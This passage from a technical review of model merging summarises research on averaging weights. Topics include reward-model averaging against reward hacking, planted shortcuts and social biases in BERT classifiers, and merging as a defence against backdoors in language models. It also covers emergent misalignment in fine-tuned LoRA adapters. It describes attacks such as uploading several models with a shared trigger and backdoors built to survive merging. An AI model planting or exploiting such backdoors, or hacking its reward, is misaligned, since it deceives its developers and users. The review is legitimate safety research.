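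Their second experiment is closer to ordinary averaging. They began a soup with the model most accurate on ImageNet, then added any other model whose task vector had a high enough mean cosine similarity with those already in the soup. The result performed about as well as the greedy soup, without testing each addition on held-out data. Alignment can therefore help choose which models to average. However, runs with very high learning rates may be both poorly aligned and inaccurate, so the filter may simply reject models that the held-out test would also have rejected.

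Diversity helps if the models differ in incidental weight changes but still agree on what the task requires. The angle between two task vectors does not distinguish this kind of diversity from disagreement about the task. A wide angle may mean that the models learned incompatible solutions, in which case averaging harms them. It may also mean that they learned the same solution but drifted in many directions that hardly affect the output, in which case averaging is safe.

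Averaging fine-tunes whose updates are at wide angles also brings the model closer to the base model. If two updates are equally long and at right angles, their average is only 0.71 times as long as either. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet often makes it less accurate on distribution-shifted tests, so moving part of the way back can restore some of that accuracy, which can look like errors cancelling even when none do.

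Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that a single fine-tune can improve in a similar way. Their method, MonoSoup, splits each layer's update into its strongest directions and the many weak ones, then rescales each part separately. It improved accuracy on the shifted tests by about one percentage point over the strongest baseline, and by up to eight for weaker fine-tunes. Because MonoSoup uses only one model, its gain can't come from errors cancelling between runs, so some of the plain soup's 3.6-point gain on the shifted tests may also come from weakening the update.

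The same work suggests that the weak directions in an update are not all noise. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deleted them from ImageNet fine-tunes, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted tests, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's squared length. On a set of 20 mostly smaller image tasks, deleting most directions did little harm.

### Reward models and wrong labels

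The differences between the image classifiers were accidental, but an experiment with language models used training data with deliberate errors. The models were reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and output one number for the answer's quality. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, with the better one labeled, then use it to train a second language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has a fault, such as a preference for long answers, the policy may learn to exploit it, which is known as reward hacking.

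In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, then averaged their weights. The runs differed in data order, learning rate and the fraction of neurons randomly switched off during training. They also began from three different points along one earlier fine-tuning run, so they shared their pretraining but did not all start from the same weights. The labels came from a larger language model prompted to imitate human preferences.

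Averaging the outputs of several reward models was already a known defence against reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the weights has an additional benefit. Suppose each run has a probability p of learning to use a given feature of the text. The feature affects the score only if an earlier part of the network extracts it and the final layer gives it weight. Averaging the outputs of very many models gives the feature an influence of p, because a fraction p of them use it in full. Averaging the weights multiplies both the extraction and the final layer's response by p, so the influence falls to p².

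A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both ensembling and weight averaging. If only one run in ten learns it, the ensemble keeps a tenth of its influence and the weight average keeps a hundredth. If a fraction p of the runs learn it, the weight average would keep p^L of its influence in a network with L such layers, because the reduction compounds across layers as described in the previous section.

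The derivation assumes that features do not overlap, that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all, and that the number of models grows without limit. Real reward models satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. The squaring also applies to valuable features that few runs learn, so it helps only to the extent that rarely learned features are harmful.

To test the idea, Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. They trained pairs of reward models on this data and compared averaging their weights with averaging their outputs. The weight average agreed with the swapped training labels less often than the ensemble did, but it was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples. It was at least as accurate as the ensemble on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data,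 and more accurate on summaries written by other models.

These differences were small. In the pair that Ramé and colleagues plot first, agreement with the swapped labels stayed between roughly 45% and 49% for the individual models, the ensemble and the weight average. Accuracy on ordinary held-out examples was about 77%, so a model unaffected by the swapped labels would have agreed with them only about 23% of the time. Averaging two models therefore removed only a small part of the memorisation. On summaries by other models, where accuracy was about 71%, the gain was less than one percentage point.

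Both reward models had seen the same wrong labels, so they shared the defect in their behaviour. But each wrong label contradicts the general pattern, and Ramé and colleagues argue that different runs memorise such exceptions in different ways. If they are right, the weight changes partly differed between the models, which allowed averaging to weaken them. Runs have less room to differ in how they learn a simple cue that works across the whole dataset. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model scored responses mainly by length, their average probably would too.

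The benefits were larger when they trained policies. They ranked the ten reward models, trained on the original labels this time, by accuracy on summaries from other models and averaged the best six. A policy trained against this average for 3,500 steps beat one trained against the best single reward model for 3,000 steps in 79.4% of comparisons. With two reward models, averaging weights also did better than averaging outputs. Larger ensembles required too many computing resources to test, so it is unknown whether the six-model average would beat a six-model ensemble.

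Training for long enough still led to reward hacking. An average of ten reward models delayed it further than an average of six, but the policy's best performance did not improve, perhaps because the four additional models were less accurate. The same language model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons. If it was biased, the reward models could learn that bias, the policy could exploit it, and the judge would count the result as an improvement.

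### Several rounds of training and averaging

The average of several fine-tunes can also serve as the starting point for new ones. In *ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2023), contributors working on different tasks each fine-tune a common model on their own datasets, and the average of the results becomes the common model for the next round. The aim is to improve the base model with each round without pooling the contributors' data.

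In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) applied a similar loop to policies trained only to be better conversational assistants. They started with Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, and trained two copies against the same reward model, with the prompts in different orders. A penalty kept each copy close to a running average of its own earlier weights. They then merged the copies and moved the result back towards the round's starting weights, usually keeping 30% of the merged update. The next round started from the resulting weights.

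They merged the copies by spherical interpolation, which keeps the merged update roughly as long as the originals. If the two updates are equally long and at right angles, this method multiplies their sum by 0.71, while a plain average would multiply it by 0.5. After the move back to 30%, an update found in only one copy keeps about 21% of its size, and a part common to both keeps about 42%.

The two copies' updates were nearly at right angles, although the training runs differed only in the order of the prompts. Merging the copies still produced a model with a higher reward than either. This counts against using alignment between updates as a general test of whether models will merge well. Ramé and colleagues also tried using Model Stock's coefficient to decide how far to move back towards the starting weights, but report that it failed because it is close to zero at such angles. In a model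 with billions of weights, two updates can share a component that is short compared with their total length but accounts for most of the improvement.

The gains shrank over the five rounds. Ramé and colleagues compared each round's model with other assistants on held-out prompts, scoring a slightly better answer 0.5, a better one 1 and a much better one 1.5, with matching negative scores for worse answers. Against Mixtral, a larger open model, a single policy trained without merging averaged 0.07, while the five rounds scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. The later rounds ran for 5,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 in the first, so the levelling off after the third may partly reflect less training.

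After three rounds, the model beat Google's updated release of Gemma 7B on all six reported benchmarks. It scored 66.8% against 55.6% on school mathematics problems, and 57.6% against 56.4% on a broad test of knowledge. These results show no sign that repeated averaging erodes skills, but Google trained its release separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

Higher reward still came with greater divergence between the policy's answers and those of the model before reinforcement learning, which Ramé and colleagues treat as a measure of forgetting. Moving back towards the starting weights reduced the divergence by a larger proportion than the reward, and successive rounds achieved more reward for the same divergence. Ramé and colleagues also confirm that optimising for reward makes a model's answers less varied.

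Both copies were trained against the same reward model, which Ramé and colleagues consider reliable only for answers close to those of the original model. If both copies learn to exploit the same flaw in the reward model through similar weight changes, merging them does not remove that behaviour. Moving the merged weights back towards the starting weights weakens the behaviour, but also weakens the improvements.

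Repeated rounds can also turn an unshared defect into a shared one. If one copy acquires a defect in the first round, about a fifth of that copy's update goes into the starting point for the second, and both new copies inherit it. Averaging leaves the starting weights unchanged, so later merges do not dilute the defect further, and only new training can remove it.

Developers of large language models have since adopted this kind of averaging. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models (2024) describes averaging models, including reward models, trained with different data or settings at each stage of fine-tuning. Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among the model's training methods. Neither report shows how the same models would have scored without averaging.

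## Planted shortcuts, social biases and memorised text

Averaging reward models trained on swapped labels removed only a little of what they had memorised, and nobody knew which weight changes held the wrong labels. In a cleaner test, described in *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) gave each language model a known defect, averaged the models, and checked whether each defect remained. The defects were artificial shortcuts, social biases and memorised news articles.

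### Shortcuts in a film-review classifier

Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. They split the training reviews into two parts, one about a fifth the size of the other. In the smaller part, they inserted made-up tokens (the word-like units of text that a language model reads) and replaced the true labels with labels that followed a rule. Under the "order" rule, the label depended on which of two tokens came first, and under the "context" rule, on which of the two appeared with a third. The larger part kept its true labels, but they added a random token to a quarter of its reviews so that reviews with tokens would not look too unusual.

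Training continued until each model followed its rule on more than 95% of held-out examples. The rules don't depend on what a review says, so a classifier that ignored the tokens would match them only about half the time. A second held-out set, with true labels, measured how well the models judged reviews.

Zaman and colleagues then averaged two models in varying proportions. When the models had learned different shortcuts, accuracy on the true labels held steady across the mixes and was sometimes higher than either model's. Accuracy on both shortcuts fell as the mix approached equal parts. As a control, they mixed one shortcut model with random weights about as far from the base model as the real fine-tuned models were. These two models had nothing in common, and accuracy on both the shortcut and the true labels fell to chance.

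In a test of shared defects, two models each learned two shortcuts, the context rule and one rule that the other model did not learn. When their weights were averaged, the context rule survived with a small loss of accuracy, while the two unshared rules faded. All three were artificial rules about tokens, so the difference can't be explained by saying that averaging preserves skills better than defects.

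The largest merge was the plain average of six models, each with its own rule. It followed none of the rules much more often than chance, and its improvement over the individual models at judging reviews was statistically significant. A single model trained on the combined data of all six still learned most of the rules. The merge's success fits the expectation that errors cancel, but it depended on all six models sharing the skill of judging reviews.

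One pair of models shared a behaviour but had learned different rules. The first used the context rule, and the second used a broader rule that depended only on which token appeared, with or without the third token. The broader rule gives the right answer on every context example, so both models passed the context test. Accuracy on the planted examples still dropped partway along the line between the two models. Zaman and colleagues think that one rule replaces the other there and that the two almost never work together. If so, a defect that appears in every constituent's test results can still weaken in the merge, as the word-overlap habit studied by Juneja and colleagues may have done.

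### The same test with pictures

*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) repeats the experiment with a small image classifier and reports the accuracy at each step along the line. During fine-tuning, half of the pictures had a small patch in one corner that revealed the right answer. For some models the clue was the patch's colour, and for others it was a pattern of grey noise. The table shows the percentage of colour-patch pictures that the merged model classified correctly. In every merge, the first model had learned the colour clue.

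| First model's share of the merge | Second model learned the noise clue | Second model also learned the colour clue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| 80% | 90.3 | 97.7 |
| 70% | 79.0 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 69.6 | 96.9 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 96.7 |
| 0% | 59.4 | 98.5 |

On pictures without a patch, every merge along the line was about 61% accurate. The colour clue added nearly 38 points to the first model's accuracy but only 4 at the midpoint. The merge with half of the update therefore kept about a tenth of the effect, and the one with 70% kept about half. A behaviour can shrink much faster than the weight change that causes it, as the arithmetic of thresholds and successive layers suggested.

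The unshared clue lasted better when the second model's training started from the first model instead of the base. Accuracy at the midpoint was 79.7% in that case, probably because the second model started with the colour clue and kept some of it. Hess and colleagues call this kind of forgetting ambivalent because it can remove a skill as easily as a shortcut.

### Which weights hold a shortcut

Zaman and colleagues explain their results by arguing that models store the knowledge they share in much the same weights and the knowledge they don't share in different ones. To test this, they used Fisher information to estimate how much each weight matters to a behaviour. A weight's Fisher information is the average squared slope of an answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, so it is large when a small change in the weight would change the answer's probability a lot.

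They measured it on 200 ordinary reviews for the skill. For the shortcut, they reversed the labels of the same reviews and added tokens that pointed to the reversed label, so that only the shortcut could give the expected answer. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values for weight i in two models, scaled so that each model's values add up to 1, their overlap measure works out as

overlap = Σ √(aᵢbᵢ)

The overlap equals 1 if both models depend on every weight to the same degree and 0 if no weight matters to both. For one pair of models, the overlap was 0.81 for the skill and 0.69 for the shortcuts. For another pair, it was 0.77 and 0.68 respectively.

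The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from only two pairs, and an overlap of 0.68 is far from separate sets of weights. The measure also counts weights that already mattered before fine-tuning, which any two fine-tuned BERT models would share. Forgetting also doesn't require separate weights, because averaging dilutes an update that only one model has, even if the other model uses the same weights for something else.

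### Age and gender bias

A planted rule is always right on the examples it governs, whereas a social bias usually reflects a looser correlation in the data. To test this more realistic case, Zaman and colleagues used a collection of tweets that records each author's age and gender. In one training set, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with equal numbers of young and old authors. In the other, young authors wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with equal numbers of men and women. Fine-tuning BERT on the first set produced a model with a gender bias, and fine-tuning it on the second produced one with an age bias.

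Their main measure, the parity gap, is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier assigns each label, summed over the labels. With two labels, this sum counts the same difference twice, so a gap of 0.185 means that one age group received the positive label about 9 percentage points more often than the other.

| Model | Age gap | Accuracy | Gender gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
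| Model with the bias in question | 0.185 | 0.877 | 0.122 | 0.872 |
| Merge of the two biased models | 0.063 | 0.871 | 0.047 | 0.867 |
| One model trained on both sets | 0.099 | 0.894 | 0.033 | 0.894 |

Merging removed about two thirds of the age gap and three fifths of the gender gap, and lowered accuracy by about half a point. A second measure, which compares how often the classifier recognises each label correctly in the two groups, fell by 68% for age and 47% for gender. Zaman and colleagues also tried two methods that edit a single model's internal representations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the author's group from them. INLP reduced the age gap to 0.076 but lowered accuracy by eight points. LEACE hardly changed the gender gap and slightly widened the age gap.

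The figures make merging look somewhat better than it is, because they come from two different weighted averages. The age result uses 30% of the age-biased model and 70% of the gender-biased one, and the gender result uses 40% and 60%. Zaman and colleagues chose these proportions using the same bias scores they report. A developer has to choose a single merge, and would need the writers' ages and genders to choose it the same way. Merging also gives the age-biased model some of the other model's gender bias, as Zaman and colleagues acknowledge.

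Training one model on both sets gave the higher accuracy and the smaller gender gap. Pooling the data weakened the correlations. If the two sets are equally large, men and young authors each wrote 65% of the positive tweets in the pooled data, instead of 80%. Pooling did not weaken the planted shortcuts, because a token still predicted the label every time its rule applied, however many other reviews were added. Zaman and colleagues therefore recommend pooling when combining the data changes the misleading correlations, or when those correlations depend on one another. Merging is better when pooling would leave each correlation intact, and it's the only option for someone who has the models but not the data.

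More recently, *BYOL* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 for Chichewa and for Māori, then merged each fine-tune with the original model. The unmerged fine-tunes did worst on English tests of social bias and toxicity, while the merges came close to the original. Accuracy in Chichewa rose from 36.9 for the original to a peak of 51.7 when the fine-tune made up 70% of the merge, though accuracy in English declined as that share grew. Merging here diluted the harm that fine-tuning had added and kept much of the new skill, but it did not make the model noticeably less biased than the original.

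### Memorised news articles

For the third experiment, Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 pieces of text from news articles. All three copies shared 1,000 of these pieces, and the other 2,000 were different for each. After ten passes over the data, the models had memorised much of it.

To measure memorisation they compared each fine-tuned model with GPT-2 as it was before fine-tuning:

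likelihood ratio = probability of the text under the untouched GPT-2 / probability of the text under the fine-tuned model

A ratio of 1.00 means fine-tuning has not made the text more probable, and a lower ratio means more memorisation. The published averages behave like ratios per token, so a value of 0.22 means the fine-tuned model gives each token of the text roughly four and a half times its original probability.

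Each constituent scored 0.22 on its own articles. The plain average of the three scored about 0.66 on articles that only one constituent had seen, and 0.24 on those that all three had seen. Two-model and four-model merges scored 0.48 and 0.76 on the unshared articles. The merge also predicted new articles better than its constituents did, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 30.6, compared with 35 to 36 for theirs. But GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.5 before fine-tuning, so merging repaired only part of the damage.

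The damage depended heavily on how long the constituents had trained:

| Passes over the data | Constituent, own articles | Merge, unshared articles | Merge, shared articles | Perplexity of constituents | Perplexity of merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 35–36 | 30.6 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 77.0 | 56.3 |

After five passes, the merge was slightly better on new articles than GPT-2 had been before fine-tuning, but after twenty it was more than twice as bad. Its score on unshared articles barely changed, even though the constituent models had memorised those articles far more thoroughly. A single model trained on all the articles always had a lower perplexity than the merge (27.5 after ten passes), but it memorised the unshared articles more strongly, with a ratio of 0.32.

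An article that the merge had entirely forgotten should score about 1.3 rather than 1.00, because the merge's perplexity on new articles was 1.3 times GPT-2's. The constituents scored about 1.48 on articles that only the other models had seen, because heavy fine-tuning had made them worse at news in general. The merge scored 0.66 on the unshared articles, so it still gave each token about twice the probability expected if it had forgotten them.

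A common attack guesses that a text was in the training data if its ratio falls below a threshold, which the attacker sets so that no more than 10% of new texts are wrongly flagged. Zaman and colleagues decided against using this attack as their measure because it could not effectively distinguish the merge from its constituents. The merge still gave its training articles noticeably better scores than new ones. Someone checking whether a particular document was in the training data might therefore do about as well against the merge as against one of its constituents, which weakens the case for merging as a way to protect privacy.

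They suggest that a developer could split a dataset, train a separate model on each part and merge the models, so that the result would be less likely to reproduce personal details found in only one part. When they held the total amount of data fixed, splitting it among more models reduced memorisation of the unshared text. But it increased memorisation of the shared text, so the method would not protect a phone number that appears in every part. It also raised perplexity on new articles, since each model had less to learn from.

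### Between the worst and the best constituent

Zaman and colleagues sum up their expectations in one assumption. On any test,

lowest score among the constituents ≤ score of the merge ≤ highest score among the constituents

The assumption is that a merged model's score on a test falls between its constituents' scores. If all the constituents share a behaviour, their scores on a test of it are close together, so the merged model must have a similar score and the behaviour survives. The assumption doesn't imply that a behaviour found in only one constituent disappears, because the scores are then far apart and the merged model could score anywhere between them, even keeping that constituent's shortcut at full strength. The evidence for forgetting comes from the experiments.

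Some of their own results fall outside the range. The GPT-2 merge predicted new articles better than its best constituent, and the six-way average judged reviews better than its constituents. The quadratic argument allows for these exceptions because it puts no upper limit on how good an average can be.

The memorisation experiment gave the opposite result when repeated with BERT. Every constituent had a perplexity of 5.98 on new articles, while merges of two, three and four models had 6.17, 6.22 and 6.68. The merges were still far better than the untouched BERT, at 26.2, but worse than any of their constituents. Averaging models that lie in a single smooth valley of the loss can't raise the loss above their mean, so these models can't all have been in one. The increases in perplexity are small, but the average of a mathematics model and a coding model has since violated the single-valley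 assumption much more severely.

### Merging as a defence against backdoors

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Developers who download a model from a public site usually don't have its training data, so they can't search it for triggers. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging the suspect model's weights with those of other models for the same task, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

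In their main experiment they fine-tuned six BERT models on film reviews. Five had triggers in 20% of their training examples, with a different kind of trigger for each model, and the sixth was clean. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of test reviews containing the trigger that the model labels as the attacker wanted.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Merged with the clean model | Five backdoored models merged | All six merged | Clean model alone |
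|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An added sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| A sentence pattern | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The clean model has no backdoor, so its rates come from ordinary mistakes on reviews that the attack has rewritten. These rates are the target, and the six-way merge came close to them for most triggers. The merged model's accuracy on normal reviews was 92.9%, slightly above the backdoored models' average of 92.4%.

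Merging five models with different backdoors removed the backdoors more effectively than merging one of them with a clean model, because the larger merge diluted each backdoor more. The number of models without a given defect mattered more than whether those models had other defects.

Models trained on other data helped less reliably. When Arora and colleagues merged the rare-word model with one clean model trained on a different set of film reviews, the trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on business and product reviews, cut the rate to 13.1%. Training length also mattered. When they merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes with a clean model trained for three, the trigger worked 67.3% of the time, the highest rate for any combination of training lengths they tried. Longer training may have made the backdoor's update too large for the clean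 model to dilute.

The defence also worked on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which Arora and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. After merging, the rare-word trigger succeeded 7% and 5% of the time. In another test, the attacker wanted a trigger phrase to make language models trained to follow instructions produce a fixed harmful text. Merging one backdoored model with one clean model reduced the success rate from 98.5% to 2%.

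That last merge scored lower than the clean model on all four general benchmarks. It answered 53.0% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 57.0% for the clean model and 45.3% for the backdoored one. A developer who knew which model was clean would do better to use it alone. Merging is useful when any of the available models might have a backdoor and nobody can tell which.

Averaging only two models often gives poor protection against planted triggers. Li, Arora and colleagues averaged a model that had a rare-word trigger with one that had a synonym trigger, and the triggers still worked 74% and 50% of the time (*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, 2025). Their alternative takes each component of the network whole from one model or the other, which breaks up changes that have to work together. They build several such combinations and use a small set of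 clean examples to choose the one that looks least affected. This reduced the rates to 42% and 39% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The backdoor in one large language model stopped working quite suddenly as more models were averaged. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), the trigger worked 92% of the time when two models were averaged, 88% with three, 17% with four, 4% with five and never with six or seven. The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a small set of test prompts, so the number of models at which the rate drops is uncertain.

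The defence depends on the models not sharing a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that when some models did share one, averaging protected only about as well as averaging fewer models. An attacker could exploit this by uploading several models with the same trigger. An attacker can also design a backdoor in a single model to survive merging, as *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes for large language models.

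## Merging misaligned models with harmless ones and with each other

Zaman and colleagues planted their shortcuts, and each one worked only when its tokens appeared. Fine-tuning can also give a model an unintended harmful disposition that needs no trigger. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned an aligned language model, one trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

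Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the effect depended on what the data implied about the author's intentions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and published the resulting models as LoRA adapters.

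These adapters make a good test of averaging, because they learned from different data and yet seem to have the same defect.

### One misaligned constituent or two

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, worked with the medical and financial adapters for two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They merged each adapter either with the other misaligned one or with a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task, using

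merged update = (1 − λ) × misaligned update + λ × partner's update

The two shares add up to 1, so λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. Before merging a misaligned model with a benign one, they rescaled the benign model's update in each part of the network to the same length as the misaligned model's. Otherwise, a 30% share of a large update could affect the merged model more than a 30% share of a small one.

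They measured two kinds of harm. Narrow harm is bad advice in the subject of the training data, such as medicine, and broad misalignment is harmful answers to general questions. The eight narrow questions closely match the eight general ones. For example, one financial question is how a financial advisor can make a quick buck, and the general version leaves out the profession. A language model judged each answer, and the score is the percentage of coherent answers that it judged misaligned.

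Retention is the merged model's score divided by the unmerged model's. When Zhou and Rodolà merged two misaligned models, they divided by the weighted average of the two models' scores. The table gives retention of broad misalignment as a percentage.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
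| 20% | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 30% | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 40% | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 50% | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 60% | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

The plain average keeps half of the first adapter's update, whatever the other adapter is. That half produces almost no broad misalignment when the other adapter is benign, but when the other is also misaligned, the two halves together produce nearly as much as either adapter alone. Retention stayed between 83% and 96% across all the mixes of two misaligned adapters, with no clear trend. The variation may be sampling noise, since each figure is based on about 480 answers.

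In the benign columns, broad misalignment also falls faster than the share of the misaligned update that the merge keeps. A merge that keeps 80% of the update keeps 62% of the broad misalignment on Qwen and 45% on Llama, and one that keeps 60% of the update keeps at most 10% of the misalignment. Hess and colleagues saw a similarly steep decline for the coloured patch in their image classifier.

### The broad misalignment fades before the narrow harm

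Merging removed less of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment. When the benign adapter made up 40% of a mix with Qwen's medical adapter, the merged model kept 10% of the medical adapter's broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. In a smaller comparison of merging methods, the corresponding values for the same kind of mix were 5% and 28%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is similar.

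Zhou and Rodolà tested four misaligned adapters at seven mixing weights. In 22 of the 28 combinations, the merged model retained significantly more of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment, and the reverse never occurred. Two more benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, gave the same count on Llama. Most of the cases with no significant difference were at the lowest and highest mixing weights, where the merge had either barely weakened the two behaviours or removed both.

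Testing a merged model with only general questions may therefore miss its harmful behavior. A tester who never asks about medicine notices a bad medical adapter because it is broadly misaligned. In a merge with 30% or 40% of a benign adapter, much of that broad misalignment may be gone while the model still gives bad medical advice. This problem does not arise in the plain average with a benign adapter, where both kinds of harm had almost disappeared.

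Both behaviours come from one update, and the merge shrinks all of it by the same factor, so the arithmetic alone does not explain the gap between them. To look for the cause, Zhou and Rodolà left out the partner and kept only a random subset of the entries in each adapter's update. With 60% of the entries, the models kept about 20% to 30% of the narrow harm and never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. They conclude that the update encodes the narrow harm more redundantly. This is plausible, since the training examples taught the narrow behaviour directly, but the experiment does not show where the redundancy comes from.

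Rescaling the partner's update does not seem to explain the result either. Without it, the mathematics adapter still removed broad misalignment faster at all five mixing weights tested. The retrieval adapter removed both behaviours even when it made up only 10% of the mix, which Zhou and Rodolà attribute to its strongly aligning effect.

All of these merges combined LoRA adapters on frozen models, and Zhou and Rodolà did not test averages of fully fine-tuned models. Their workshop paper covers two models and two kinds of bad advice. They wrote the financial questions themselves and treat the medical results as stronger evidence. The judge seems to have been reasonably reliable, since a second language model agreed with it well beyond chance and a person who labelled 62 of the answers agreed on 90% of them.

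### Why different bad advice can produce the same defect

In the earlier variance formula, the averaged models shared a defect when they had all learned it from the same data. The medical and financial adapters had no training examples in common, yet their broad misalignment behaves like a shared defect when they are averaged. This is probably because the base model could already behave badly in general, and both kinds of training drew on that ability.

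In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the first strong evidence that fine-tuning can shift the activations of separate misaligned models in similar directions. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text, and a direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in them. Suppressing a direction taken from one misaligned model also reduced the misalignment of others.

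Nadaf measured this convergence in Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports adapters for Qwen2.5-14B. The adapters' activation shifts scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means they point the same way, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of the same size.

Nadaf then looked for the source of the shared direction in the model as it was before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped hundreds of times more than chance would predict.

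Removing these few directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding these few directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning uses a reckless character the model can already represent.

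This explanation is incomplete. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention was not specific to broad misalignment. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All of these measurements come from one model.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model had components in common as well as directions. They ranked each fine-tune's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how strongly each head pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. They then replaced the output of each fine-tune's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, which changed the rate of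 misaligned answers as follows.

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads' outputs were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tune to another, which restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for harmful answers. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the test used only nine prompts and the medical fine-tune generated all the answers used to measure that preference.

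Adapters can share directions and heads without having changed the same weights. If two adapters push the activations in the same direction through different weights, averaging halves each push, and the two halves can add up to about one full push. The two BERT models that Zaman and colleagues trained on a narrow and a broad token rule may have behaved differently because their rules did not work together. For merging, therefore, two models with the same bad behaviour share a defect if their changes reinforce each other inside the network.

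Other results support convergence but suggest limits to it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to reach a different solution by changing the learning schedule, but none of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that fine-tuning tends to reach the harmful solution even by a different route. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many subjects depends on the same internal directions, so damaging them in one subject also damages safe behaviour in the others. But in the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the effects of bad training spread less from tasks that the aligned model had not learned well. If a defect stays within the subject where it began, another specialist is less likely to share it.

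When Nadaf added together four adapters, each trained on bad data from one subject, the merged model preserved roughly the effect of one adapter but did not accumulate all four. This is close to what Zhou and Rodolà found. Nadaf measured how much more probable the merge made a set of misaligned answers. The rise was 116 units of log-probability, and Nadaf's figures imply about 118 for a single adapter. The merge's rise was far smaller than the sum of the four separate rises, and smaller than three of the four adapters produced alone. The measure is a poor guide to misalignment, though, because one adapter trained on harmless data from four subjects reached 115.

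### A capability that the parents cannot supply

Averaging can preserve a behaviour that both models have, but training on two datasets together sometimes produces a capability that training on either alone does not. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One of the two oracles to be merged had learned to classify activations, and the other had learned to answer questions about the hidden instructions behind them. A third oracle was trained jointly on both tasks.

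The oracles had to recover a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of them had practised. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, while the joint oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The merges did much better on classification, one of the trained skills, where the best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's ability.

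Geometry explains part of the shortfall. Any weighted merge of the parents has the form

α × (first parent's update) + β × (second parent's update)

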